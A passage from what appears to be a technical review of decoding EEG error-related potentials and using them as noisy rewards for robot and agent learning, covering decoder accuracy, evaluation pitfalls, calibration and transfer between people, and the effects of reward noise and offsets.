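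Support vector machines instead find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and this boundary may be curved. Riemannian methods describe each epoch by a covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together. These matrices lie on a curved surface, so the methods measure distances along it, project the matrices onto a flat space and apply a linear classifier there. A plain covariance matrix does not depend on the order of the samples. Software can preserve timing information by adding the average error response as extra channels, so that the matrix also records how closely the epoch follows that average.

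EEGNet is a small neural network that learns its own filters. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* describes its first layer as picking out frequencies and its second as combining electrodes. A version for three electrodes has 2,017 adjustable parameters, few enough to suit the small datasets in this field. The Deep-Match work initializes such filters with a known response shape instead of random values, and reports more reliable detection in people who were not in the training data.

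### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

To turn the probability into a reward of +1 or −1, the system needs a threshold. Its performance then has two parts:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{errors flagged}}{\text{all errors}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{correct actions passed}}{\text{all correct actions}}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

Suppose a robot makes 20 errors in 100 actions, and a decoder correctly classifies 80 per cent of the errors and 80 per cent of the correct actions. It flags 16 of the 20 errors. It passes 64 of the 80 correct actions and wrongly flags the other 16, so half of its 32 flags are false. Its raw accuracy is (16 + 64)/100, or 80 per cent. A program that always answered "correct" would have the same raw accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 80 per cent for the decoder but 50 per cent for the program.

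In general, if errors make up a share π of all actions, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

With the same decoder, 80 per cent of alarms are correct when half the actions are wrong, but only 17 per cent are when one action in twenty is wrong. As a robot learns and makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms is therefore false, even if the decoder stays equally good. How much this harms learning depends on the algorithm.

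*Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface(BCI)* used ErrPs to adapt a device that people control by looking at flickering targets. For one user, the ErrP decoder reached 97.7 per cent accuracy but had a sensitivity of zero, meaning it detected none of the errors.

Moving the threshold raises one rate and lowers the other. Lopes-Dias and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the product of the two rates in each person's calibration data. To compare decoders without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random error epoch gets a higher score than a random correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Like balanced accuracy, the AUC does not depend on how often errors occur, so a decoder with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when errors are rare.

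### Single-trial results

A decoder can be tested offline, on finished recordings, or online, where it has to classify each response during the session using only the data collected so far. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) ran online tests in which people gestured to a robot and it moved left, right or forward, not always as they intended. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) compared five decoders offline on data from people left out of training. Their best results appear below, with others from reviews and individual experiments.

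| Whose error | Test | People | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, speeded choice with a joystick | Offline | 16 | Sensitivity and specificity above 87.5% | Chavarriaga and colleagues |
| Own, typing dictated numbers | Offline | 9 | Sensitivity 69%, specificity 52% | Chavarriaga and colleagues |
| Own, wrong responses | Offline, new people | 40 | AUC 0.87 | Wyman and Hirshfield |
| A cursor's, two datasets | Offline, new people | 6 and 11 | AUC 0.79 and 0.86 | Wyman and Hirshfield |
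| A surgical robot's, observed on video | Offline | 16 | AUC 0.67 | *Evaluating robotic actions* |
| A cursor's and two robot arms', observed | Online | 12 | Accuracy about 73.5% | Iturrate and colleagues, in Fidêncio and colleagues |
| A robot arm's on a grid, observed | Online | 8 | Accuracy about 60% | Fidêncio and colleagues |
| A robot's choice of drilling target, observed | Online | 2 | Accuracy about 54% | Achanccaray and colleagues |
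| A robot's, in response to a gesture | Online | 7 per robot | Balanced accuracy 91% (simulated), 90% (real) | Kim and colleagues |
| A robot arm's, under manual control | Online, onset unknown to decoder | 15 | Sensitivity 70%, specificity 86.8% | Lopes-Dias and colleagues |

The table cannot be used to rank the decoders because the studies use different measures and tasks, but it does show that results depend heavily on the task. The 90 per cent results come from a task with three distinct movements, one of which the user had just asked for. The lowest result that Achanccaray and colleagues report, 54 per cent, comes from only two people.

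People's own errors are not always easier to decode. The typists made mistakes on at most 3.6 per cent of keystrokes, which left few examples for training and testing. Even with 20 errors in the test data, a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Online tests on people's own errors are less common. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe one in which a decoder corrected wrong key presses as they happened and reduced the error rate for five of seven people.

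The classifier often matters less than the task. In 2014, Chavarriaga and colleagues had the impression that different methods performed about equally well, usually between 70 and 80 per cent. In the 2026 comparison, EEGNet and a Riemannian method both scored about 0.79 on the smaller cursor dataset, but EEGNet was clearly better on people's own errors (0.87 against 0.79).

### Movement without a clear onset

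When a cursor jumps from square to square, the decoder makes one decision per step. A robot in continuous motion can go wrong at any moment, so the decoder has to slide its window along the recording and decide repeatedly. Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested a new window every 18 milliseconds. A correct reach took about two seconds, or roughly 110 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 67 per cent of correct reaches would contain at least one. The real risk is lower because overlapping windows are far from independent, but a decoder that works well on single epochs can still fail on continuous movement. The group reduced the risk by requiring two consecutive windows to exceed the threshold.

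The reported sensitivity of 70 per cent may be slightly too high, because any alarm after the fault counted as a hit. When the decoder missed the fault, the arm stood still until the end of the trial, which gave the decoder more time for a chance hit than it had for a false alarm on a correct reach. However, every participant's detections clustered within a second of the fault, so chance probably explains few of them.

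Performance can drop much more when a decoder has to pick errors out of background EEG. In *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System*, a decoder distinguished error epochs from correct ones with 82 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for always choosing the more common class, but it detected only 32 per cent of errors in background EEG. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023) links long interactions to many false positives. It provides recordings from eight people wearing a motorized elbow brace that introduced errors, partly so that others can work on the problem.

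Chavarriaga and colleagues suggest using the increase in theta power that follows an error, because it is less sensitive to exact timing than the shape of the wave is. The timing of the error response can also vary with which sense receives the feedback. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) trained one network on several kinds of feedback, adding artificially varied copies of the data, and found the largest gains when feedback came through several senses or when the senses received conflicting feedback.

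### Small, frequent and unnoticed errors

Errors that the observer doesn't notice produce little signal for a decoder to detect. In one of the two groups that Liu and colleagues studied, people noticed 79 per cent of the 6-degree rotations but only 37 per cent of the 3-degree ones. For the smallest rotation, the late positive wave averaged 0.47 microvolts when they noticed it and 0.12 when they did not. The computer still labels the missed rotations as errors, so the training data include errors that produced almost no response.

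In *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, a classifier distinguished people's own errors from their correct responses with an AUC of only 0.61. Its output was stronger for errors that people reported than for those they did not.

Distinguishing small errors from large ones is harder still. Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people watched a simulated robot, and a decoder told small errors from large ones with about 70 per cent accuracy for one observer and 60 per cent for the other. In a later experiment with a real arm and four observers, a decoder separated errors from correct movements 80 per cent of the time but could not separate large errors from small ones. A reward scaled to the size of the error would therefore be less reliable than one based only on whether the movement was right or wrong.

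Frequent errors evoke weaker responses. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe experiments with error rates of 40 and 50 per cent, in which the ErrP was smaller but kept its shape. Its persistence at these rates is also evidence that the response does not depend on rarity alone. An untrained agent may be wrong half the time or more, whereas in most of the robot experiments that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, errors were programmed into 20 to 35 per cent of trials.

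Boredom also weakens the error response. It set in during the second half of a maze task that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed. A decoder calibrated while the observer is fresh may therefore miss more errors later in the session.

### How tests inflate accuracy

Some published figures are higher than a working system would achieve. One cause is leakage, in which information from the test data influences the decoder. Windows of 450 milliseconds that start 18 milliseconds apart share 96 per cent of their samples. If a random split puts one in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, the decoder is tested on almost the same data it was trained on.

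Choosing settings on the test data has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated and useless features on 100 trials, half of them errors. Each should score 50 per cent, but the best of the 20 typically scores about 59 per cent. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the feature on one set of trials and measuring its accuracy on another.

Even without overlap or selection, a random split mixes trials from the whole session, so the decoder trains on trials from both before and after each test trial. A live system has only earlier trials and has to work despite changes in attention and electrode contact. Lopes-Dias and colleagues avoided this mixing by calibrating on the first eight blocks and testing on the last four. Liu and colleagues held out a whole run at a time when they tuned their threshold.

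Wyman and Hirshfield used a stricter test, with people whose data was not used in training, and scaled each new person's data with values from the training group. They also used a causal filter. A non-causal filter calculates each sample partly from later ones, which a live system would not have yet, so it can produce higher accuracy than a live system could achieve.

Other problems come from the experiment itself, and splitting the data differently will not remove them. If the target is always on the right, every wrong step goes left and the observer's eyes may follow it. A decoder could then do well by detecting eye movements. Chavarriaga and colleagues recommend balancing the targets' positions or movements, although most studies they reviewed found that the eyes had little influence on decoding. Liu and colleagues rotated the cursor's path clockwise or anticlockwise at random for the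 same reason.

Errors can also look different from correct actions. In the study by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, the robot arm stopped and rose on error trials but kept moving on correct ones. Some of the response may have been to the sudden change in motion, whether or not people judged it an error. The cleanest control is to use the same movement in both cases. For example, a cursor can step left when the target is on the left in some trials and on the right in others.

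Such a control is harder to arrange in a realistic task. *Evaluating robotic actions* (2025) used 64 electrodes to record EEG from 16 volunteers without surgical experience as they silently judged a robot arm's actions. Each volunteer watched 1,000 clips, 1.5 seconds long, of the arm pressing a rod against organs in a model torso. In 35 per cent of the clips, the robot missed the marked tissue or pressed too lightly. The decoder combined xDAWN filters, Riemannian features and LDA.

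The researchers aligned the epochs to the start of the clip because it was hard to define when an action became visibly wrong. The usual early error waves did not appear. The AUC was 0.60 for the first part of the epoch, 0.58 for the middle and 0.67 for the last part (1.35 to 2 seconds). The researchers suggest that people had to keep checking the position, length and pressure of the cut until the end.

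The responses may have a simpler explanation, because good and bad clips also differed in brightness at the marked spot. Lights on the organs went out if the robot pressed correctly and stayed on, fully or partly, if it did not. The volunteers could hardly have judged the pressure without these lights, but the researchers acknowledge that the difference in brightness may have affected the responses. The random five-fold split also mixed early and late trials, and the researchers chose the three time intervals using the same recordings on which they tested them. That choice probably mattered little, since the intervals together cover the whole epoch.

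An AUC of 0.67 is therefore weak evidence that a decoder can detect judgements of surgical skill, and the volunteers had no task other than watching. The response would also come too late to be of much use for stopping a dangerous movement. For training a robot between operations, a two-second delay would matter much less than the many wrong labels.

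## Calibrating a decoder and moving it between people

Most decoders learn from labelled recordings of the person who will use them. Collecting these recordings takes time and must happen before the agent can receive its first reward. Since 2011, several groups have tried to reuse recordings from other people or earlier tasks instead.

### Differences between people, sessions and tasks

A linear decoder gives a fixed weight to the voltage at each electrode and moment. Weights that suit one person may not suit another, because differences in brain anatomy can change where and how strongly the same activity reaches the scalp, and the electrodes never sit in quite the same position. The error-related potential (ErrP) also differs between people in timing, size and distribution over the scalp, according to *A comparative study on adaptive subject-independent classification models* (Schönleitner,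 Otter and colleagues, 2019). In that study's data, epochs after errors seemed to vary more between people than epochs after correct actions.

A difference in timing between users can reverse the evidence as well as weaken it. When a cursor disobeys its user, the response is typically positive at 320 milliseconds and negative at 450. If another user's response comes 130 milliseconds later, its positive peak falls at 450 milliseconds, where the decoder's weights are fitted to a negative one. The decoder then treats a strong error response as evidence that the action was correct.

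In *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders*, Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) use the term "concept shift" for cases where the same pattern of voltages has a different meaning in different people. They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which the recordings differ overall, for example because one person's signals are stronger. Both can cause negative transfer, where adding other people's data makes a decoder worse than one trained on the user's data alone. In one of their examples, two sessions from the same person overlapped heavily, but recordings from two people doing the same task formed separate clusters.

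The signal also drifts within one person. In *Explicit Modelling of Subject Dependency in BCI Decoding* (2025), Romani, Paissan and colleagues attribute this partly to growing fatigue and physiological changes between sessions. Schönleitner and colleagues nevertheless considered ErrPs stable enough to leave drift within a session out of their model. Switching to a new task often changes the signal more than recording on a new day, because people may take more or less time to recognise an error in the new task.

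### Half an hour before the first reward

Suppose a decoder needs 100 examples of errors, errors occur on 20 per cent of trials, and a trial lasts 4 seconds. Calibration then takes

$$\frac{100}{0.20} = 500 \text{ trials}, \qquad 500 \times 4 \text{ s} = 2000 \text{ s} \approx 33 \text{ minutes}$$

Published calibration times are close to this. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* (2024) reports that calibration usually takes 20 to 30 minutes and can be monotonous and tiring. Iturrate and colleagues reported an average of 25 minutes. Their robot arm made more than three times as many movements during calibration as during a learning run, so most of the observer's effort went into calibrating the decoder.

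Raising the error rate to 35 per cent would cut the time needed to collect the same 100 examples to 19 minutes, or 286 trials, but frequent errors evoke weaker responses. A faster task also saves time, if the machine can move fast enough. Neither change shortens the fitting of the cap, which Schönleitner and colleagues say can take almost an hour with some systems.

### Reusing data from another task

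If the response peaks 50 milliseconds later in a new task, software can shift the new epochs 50 milliseconds earlier and then apply the old weights. Iturrate's group tested such a latency correction between tasks in which people observed errors. Without the correction, a decoder from the earlier task always did worse than one trained on the new task. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* reports an accuracy of about 81 per cent with the correction. Estimating the delay requires some recordings from the new task, and the correction cannot help if the wave changes shape.

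Another way to save time is to calibrate the decoder on errors that people only observe, which are quicker to collect, and then use it while they interact with the machine. In a 2016 experiment with eight people, described in the same article, Kim and Kirchner reached a balanced accuracy of 79 per cent this way, compared with 75 per cent for a decoder trained on other people's interaction errors. However, four of the eight would have done better with a decoder trained on their own interaction errors.

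Poole and Lee (2023), in *Error-related Potential Variability*, tested transfer in both directions with nine people and only four electrodes. In one game, a square moved towards a goal and went the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. In the other, modelled on Flappy Bird, a circle had to avoid obstacles. People both played each game and watched a program play it. For the obstacle game, Poole and Lee chose a partly trained program that still made frequent mistakes.

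Errors were easier to detect when people played than when they watched. Moving a decoder to a different game or role typically lowered its balanced accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. For three of the four combinations of game and role, the best substitute for matching training data was data from the same game in the other role, which suggests that the game mattered more than the role.

Decoders trained while people watched and tested while they played did better than decoders trained and tested the other way around. Poole and Lee point out that errors may simply be easier to detect during play, whatever the training data. Either way, the result is inconvenient for reward learning, where people usually watch.

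### Decoders trained on other people

Researchers use leave-one-subject-out testing to estimate how well a decoder would work on a new person. They train it on everyone in a dataset except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person. In the first such test with ErrPs, in 2011, Iturrate's group trained on three people and tested on a fourth. Accuracy averaged 70 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for decoders trained on each person's own data. In 2017 Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on 16 people and reached 74 per cent accuracy on ten others.

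Schönleitner and colleagues found a larger loss in their Munich experiment. Twelve people gave a cursor directional commands, and it moved the wrong way on about 35 per cent of 500 trials. Personal decoders reached a balanced accuracy of 88.3 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for the pooled decoder. Part of the gap may be due to testing the personal decoders with tenfold cross-validation, which can mix early and late trials.

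Lopes-Dias and colleagues found no such loss with their faulty robot arm. A decoder trained on the other 14 participants had a sensitivity of 72.6 per cent and a specificity of 87.9 per cent, compared with 70.0 and 86.8 per cent for personal decoders. The pooled decoder tended to improve results for people whose personal decoder was below average and worsen them for those whose personal decoder was above average. Personal decoders may have done no better overall because each had only 72 errors to learn from.

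In June 2026 Wyman and Hirshfield reported leave-one-subject-out results for their decoder, ERP-XTTN, and four other decoders. ERP-XTTN averages the difference between error and correct epochs across the training group and extracts up to four template waves from that average. In a new epoch it finds the peaks, compares their shapes with the templates and combines the result with a measure of the waves' size. The balanced accuracies in the table use a fixed threshold of 0.5, because a new user would have no data for choosing a better one.

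| Errors | People | ERP-XTTN, three electrodes | Best decoder, three electrodes | Best decoder, full cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cursor's, after the person's key press | 11 | 76.6% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| A cursor's, under observation | 6 | 70.8% | 71.1% | 75.7% |
| The person's own | 40 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 86.8% |

The first row uses the public release of the Munich recordings. Wyman and Hirshfield compare their 76.6 per cent from three electrodes with the Munich group's 72.7 per cent from 27. The Munich group published its figure again in a journal article, *Calibration-Free Error-Related Potential Decoding with Adaptive Subject-Independent Models* (Schönleitner, Otter and colleagues, 2020). The comparison is rough because the two groups filtered the data differently and the Munich group tested only each person's last 100 trials. The improvement is not specific to ERP-XTTN, since the small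 network EEGNet did slightly better under the same conditions.

ERP-XTTN's advantage is that people can inspect its decisions. When Wyman and Hirshfield turned the templates upside down, the AUC of the shape-matching part fell from 0.81 to 0.19 on the Munich data. Its decisions had reversed, which shows that they depended on the shape of the wave.

A badly placed threshold can also lower a decoder's accuracy. For people's own errors, the Riemannian decoder had an AUC of 0.79 with three electrodes but a balanced accuracy of only 57 per cent. It ranked most error epochs above correct ones, but the fixed threshold was in the wrong place. Correcting the threshold might take only a few labelled trials, far fewer than retraining the whole decoder.

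Training data can also come from a simulator. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* describes a decoder trained on 15 simulated people with 1,200 epochs each. The simulated error response had peaks at 200, 250, 320 and 450 milliseconds, and its timing could shift by up to 100 milliseconds from trial to trial. Balanced accuracy was 72.9, 62.7, 71.0 and 70.8 per cent on four test sets. The decoder performed roughly as well as pooled decoders, although it was trained without any brain recordings.

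### Aligning recordings without labels

Euclidean alignment tries to make people's recordings more alike before the decoder sees them. For each person, software averages the covariance matrices of some early epochs and uses the result, Σ̄, to transform every epoch *X*:

$$\tilde{X} = \bar{\Sigma}^{-1/2} X$$

This puts everyone's channels on the same scale and removes their average correlations. It needs no labels, and Lopes and colleagues estimate it from the first 24 epochs. They found it helped decoders shared between people, but tested it only on real and imagined movements. The formula cannot correct the timing of a late error response, because it multiplies the voltages at every moment by the same matrix.

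Lopes and colleagues also tried giving each person in the training group a separate first stage in the network, followed by a shared classifier. This separated the classes better for people in the group. But a new person has no first stage, so the software used 48 labelled trials to choose another person's and adjust it.

### A few labelled trials

The Munich group's pooled decoder used linear discriminant analysis. To adapt it, they moved its average epochs for errors and for correct actions towards the new person's:

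$$\mu_c \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\mu_c + \lambda\,\bar{x}_c$$

Here μ_c is the stored average for class *c*, and x̄_c is the average of the new person's epochs in that class so far. With λ = 0.019, the starting average keeps 15 per cent of its weight after 100 updates (0.981¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15). They did not update the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from so few trials.

Adapting the decoder on the first 50 trials brought no improvement. After about 100 trials the adapted decoder was clearly better than the original, and after about 300 it approached 84.2 per cent. The group chose λ by looking at the results, so this figure may be slightly too high. At 4 seconds each, 300 trials take 20 minutes. A decoder trained from scratch on the same trials did only slightly worse, so the main benefit of adaptation is having a usable decoder from the first trial. The 2020 article reports an average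 gain of 3.8 percentage points after 85 trials, with a standard deviation of 5.1, so some people probably gained nothing.

Gains are larger for other kinds of EEG. In *Leveraging Transfer Learning and User-Specific Updates for Rapid Training of BCI Decoders*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on five people and updated it with about 3.3 minutes of data from a sixth. Accuracy rose by 10 points for telling open eyes from closed ones and by nearly 19 for telling fist pumps from rest. But these states last for seconds, and people spent half their time in each. In a task with 4-second trials and errors on 20 per cent of them, 3.3 minutes would yield 50 trials, only ten of them with errors.

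Romani and colleagues studied a case closer to ErrPs, the brief responses to targets in a game where non-targets outnumbered targets nine to one. For most of their networks, the first batch of 60 epochs brought most of the gain, but one network kept improving. The correlation between its predicted labels and the true ones rose from 0.61 to 0.64 after one batch and to 0.69 after four. Ten errors may therefore be enough for a useful adjustment, but this would need to be tested with ErrPs.

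### Adapting without labels

Labels are usually unavailable in live use, so the decoder has to adapt using its own predictions. The Munich group tried this too. Within 50 trials, their decoder was performing worse than the pooled version it had started from, a decline they call an "unlearning effect", and it ended at 68.5 per cent. Adapting this way improved decoding for four of the twelve people and worsened it for five.

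Much of the harm arises because errors are rarer than correct actions. Suppose the decoder has a sensitivity and specificity of 73 per cent each. At the experiment's error rate of 35 per cent, 41 per cent of the epochs it flags as errors are responses to correct actions, and all of these go into the average for errors. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the share rises to 60 per cent, so most of the "error" average would come from correct actions. The results fit this explanation. Self-adaptation worked for people whose starting accuracy was above the mean, provided that labelled adaptation also worked for them. Schönleitner and colleagues suggest adapting less when the decoder is unsure, but they did not test this.

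The problem gets worse as the agent learns, because its errors become rarer and false alarms make up a growing share of what the decoder learns from.

### Pretrained EEG models

Large networks pretrained on EEG from many people and tasks might need less calibration. During pretraining they learn without task labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a recording. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten such models on 58 tasks and found ErrP detection especially difficult. The models scored about 0.49 to 0.54 on this two-class task, where chance is 0.5.

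The recordings appear to be the six-person observed-cursor dataset in the table above, on which EEGNet reached 71 per cent with three electrodes, so the responses are detectable. But the benchmark's main test is difficult because it freezes the pretrained network, trains only a linear classifier on top, and uses at most 40 EEG epochs per person and class.

Pretraining looked more useful when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each task. Nine of the ten models then had a better average rank across tasks than EEGNet trained from scratch. Fine-tuning still requires labelled data from the task, though not necessarily from the new user.

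A common test of these models on error detection uses data from 26 people who watched a spelling device choose letters, with 340 trials each. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) describes a weakness in the usual procedure. Researchers train four versions of a model, each leaving out a different four of the 16 people with labelled data, but test all four versions on the same ten people. The spread of the four scores shows how much the choice of training data matters, but it doesn't measure how much people the model wasn't trained on differ from one another.

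### Where the labels come from

Every calibration method except unlabelled adaptation requires the experimenter to label which events were errors, and the experimenter has usually planted those errors. In the Munich experiment, a program sent the cursor the wrong way at random, and all other movements counted as correct. The decoder learns to separate these two groups. The experimenter then scores it against the same labels, so a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent measures agreement with the experimenter's definition of an error, not with the observer's opinion.

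The two probably coincide in a simple cursor task. This is less clear in the obstacle game. Poole and Lee labelled collisions as errors, but a player may see a collision coming and react before it happens. A player may also dislike a clumsy move that hits nothing. If the decoder detects the brain's response to that move, the test counts it as a false alarm. The circle was immune for a second after each collision, and the players did not know whether hitting something during that time was a mistake. Poole and Lee left those collisions unlabelled.

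Some apparent false alarms might therefore be real responses. Wyman and Hirshfield found that epochs the decoder wrongly flagged as errors resembled true error responses more than the epochs it correctly passed did. This is weak evidence, because a decoder flags anything that looks like an error response, including random noise that happens to resemble one. Asking people about the flagged movements would be more informative. Simulated training data do not avoid the circularity, because the simulator's peaks come from averages that earlier researchers obtained using their own labelled errors.

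If an experimenter can label every action, the agent could learn from those labels without the brain signal. A decoder is therefore useful for reward learning only when it works on unlabelled actions, often in a different task from the one used for calibration. This makes transfer between tasks essential, whereas transfer between people mainly saves time. Even if the decoder works in a new task, the observer's response there may not reflect a preference.

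### People whose responses cannot be decoded

Decoders perform much better for some people than for others, which an average doesn't show. In the Munich data, all five decoders in Wyman and Hirshfield's comparison had an AUC of at least 0.97 for one participant and only about 0.60 to 0.61 for another. If the scores for the two classes are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most about 58 per cent. For one of the 40 people who made their own errors, the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 depending on the decoder.

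A decoder trained on a person's own data does not always outperform these decoders, which had no training data from that person. For one Munich participant, the pooled decoder beat the personal one, and further adaptation did not help. Xavier Fidêncio writes in the doctoral thesis *Machine learning-based strategies for detection and application of neurobiological error-related reinforcement signals* that high accuracy is difficult to reach for many individuals and that brain-computer interfaces may need extensive calibration every day.

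A decoder can score low even when the person noticed the errors, because the brain's response may be weak at the scalp or muscle activity may mask it. A low score may also come from an ordinary lapse of attention, in which case another session could go better.

Published averages can leave out difficult cases. One set of recordings used to test the simulator-trained decoder came from ten people playing a snake game, but the analysis covered only seven. Two dropped out because of technical problems and one because they had slept badly and felt extremely tired. Leaving them out is reasonable in an experiment, but a robot that learns from its owner's brain signals would also have to work when the owner is tired.

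## Learning algorithms for unreliable brain-derived rewards

Even a carefully calibrated decoder gives the agent many false rewards, but the agent can still learn if these errors are spread evenly enough across its actions to average out.

### Averaging over false rewards

Take again a reward of +1 when the decoder detects no error and −1 when it detects one. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) and *b* the miss rate (1 − sensitivity). The expected rewards are

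$$\text{correct action: } (1-a)(+1) + a(-1) = 1-2a$$

$$\text{wrong action: } b(+1) + (1-b)(-1) = 2b-1$$

and the gap between them is 2(1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, a correct action earns +0.6 on average and a wrong one −0.4. A perfect decoder would give +1 and −1, so the noise halves the gap between them but keeps their order. The order holds as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At exactly 1, the decoder flags correct and wrong actions equally often, so the reward is useless. Above 1, the agent learns to prefer the wrong action.

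When the agent rarely errs, most of the decoder's alarms are false, but the average rewards for correct and wrong actions stay the same. A learner that averages its rewards therefore works better when errors are rare than a decoder that retrains itself on its own alarms.

An agent needs more tries to detect a smaller gap. If it tries two actions *n* times each, the difference between their average rewards has a standard error of up to √(2/*n*). For the gap to be twice that error, *n* has to be about 8/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number of tries. A balanced accuracy of 75 per cent gives a gap of 1 and requires about 8 tries of each action. At 60 per cent the gap is 0.4 and the agent needs about 50 tries of each, and at 55 per cent it needs about 200.

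Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for language models whose answers are graded by imperfect automatic tests. In their analysis, noise slows learning but does not change the end result as long as 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, and learning reverses when it is negative. When they added artificial noise to the grades of a small model that wrote Python programs, learning reversed where they had predicted. In a similar experiment, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the peak test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 as both error rates rose from 5 to 30 per cent. But the peak was still 0.781 with both rates at 50 per cent, when the grades contain no information about correctness, so peak scores are a poor measure of how much the model learned from the grades.

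A language model can also produce far more graded attempts than a person can watch. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) allowed for 1,000 brain-derived labels. Collecting them would take 25 minutes at the pace of the paper's calibration session, which showed one action every 1.5 seconds. If each combination of state and action were labelled 50 times, with a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent, 1,000 labels would cover only 20 combinations.

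### Errors that nobody notices

The calculation above uses one miss rate for all wrong actions. Suppose observers rarely react to one bad move, so that its miss rate is 0.9. That move earns 2 × 0.9 − 1 = +0.8 on average, more than the +0.6 for the correct move, so further training strengthens the agent's preference for the bad move.

An average miss rate can hide a bad move that the decoder always misses. If that move accounts for a tenth of all errors and the decoder misses 23 per cent of the others, the overall miss rate is still about 0.3. Learning makes the problem worse, because the agent stops making the errors that the decoder catches and keeps making the one it misses.

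If the observer doesn't notice that a move is wrong, the decoder should flag it about as often as a correct one, and both earn +0.6. The wrong move earns more than the correct one only if it looks more ordinary. This could happen if the correct move is a sudden swerve around an obstacle and the wrong one continues smoothly towards it.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, measured how much the decoder's accuracy, averaged over people, varied across combinations of position and move in a maze game. Mean accuracy was 75 per cent for both wrong and correct moves, but the standard deviation was 13 percentage points for wrong moves and 7 for correct ones. The decoder recognised 77 per cent of moves into a wrong square and 72 per cent of errors in which the agent stayed where it was.

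Some of this spread is chance, since each combination had a limited number of trials. Even an error two standard deviations below the mean would be detected about half the time and earn roughly zero, compared with +0.5 for a correct move. Detection is therefore uneven in the averages, but wrong moves still earn less than correct ones. However, the spread for wrong moves was about twice as large within one person's data, and errors in a maze are easy to see.

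### Rewards that favour long episodes

An episode is one run of a task, for instance from the start until the cursor reaches its target. The agent tries to maximise the total reward over the episode, which creates a problem that comparing single actions does not reveal.

Take a cursor one step from its target, again with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. Stepping onto the target earns +0.6 and ends the episode. Stepping away, coming back and then stepping onto the target earns −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.8, so the detour pays. If *r* is the reward a perfect decoder would give, the expected reward from the real one is

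$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-a-b)\,r + (b-a)$$

The first term shrinks the reward, which is harmless apart from the delay. The second is an offset, here +0.1, that the agent receives at every step, so the two extra steps of the detour add 0.2 to its reward.

A low discount factor can hide the offset. With the factor of 0.4 that Iturrate and colleagues used, the detour is worth −0.06 and the direct step 0.6. At 0.9 the detour is worth 0.63, more than the direct step, and tasks that need long plans need a high discount factor. Poole and Lee describe the same fault in agents trained with explicit feedback. People tended to give more praise than blame, and agents with high discount factors kept collecting praise instead of finishing the task. The fault disappeared when the experimenters made the task continuing, so that reaching the goal did not cut off later rewards.

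Designers have chosen various reward values for the decoder's two outputs. The table shows the average reward from four of these choices at the same error rates.

| Reward for no error / error | Correct step | Wrong step | One step away and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| +1 / 0 | +0.80 | +0.30 | +1.10 |
| +1 / −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.13 | +0.88 |
| 0 / −1 | −0.20 | −0.70 | −0.90 |

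The last row, which uses only penalties, has the opposite fault. The agent is penalized at every step, so it gains by ending the episode early, even if it has to crash to do so.

Graded rewards have offsets too. Suppose the decoded error probability *p* averages 0.3 after correct steps and 0.7 after wrong ones. Kim uses 1 − *p* as the reward, which averages +0.7 after correct steps and +0.3 after wrong ones. This reward is never negative, so the cursor's total reward is 1.7 with the detour and 0.7 without it. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* uses 0.5 − *p*, which averages +0.2 and −0.2. Both routes then total 0.2, and any discounting favours the direct one.

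Centring works only if the decoder's averages lie equally far above and below 0.5. If *p* averages 0.2 and 0.6, the reward 0.5 − *p* averages +0.3 and −0.1, and the detour earns a total of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the direct route. The offset also stops mattering if all episodes have the same length or if a task reward outweighs it. Both robot-arm projects add a task reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a weight of 0.5 on the brain term lowered the success rate below that of the task reward alone.

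### Contextual bandits

Offsets do no harm if every episode consists of a single action. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) studied such a task in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, using a version of their earlier gesture experiment. A sensor turned each gesture into four numbers, and the robot arm had to learn which movement to make in response. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next context.

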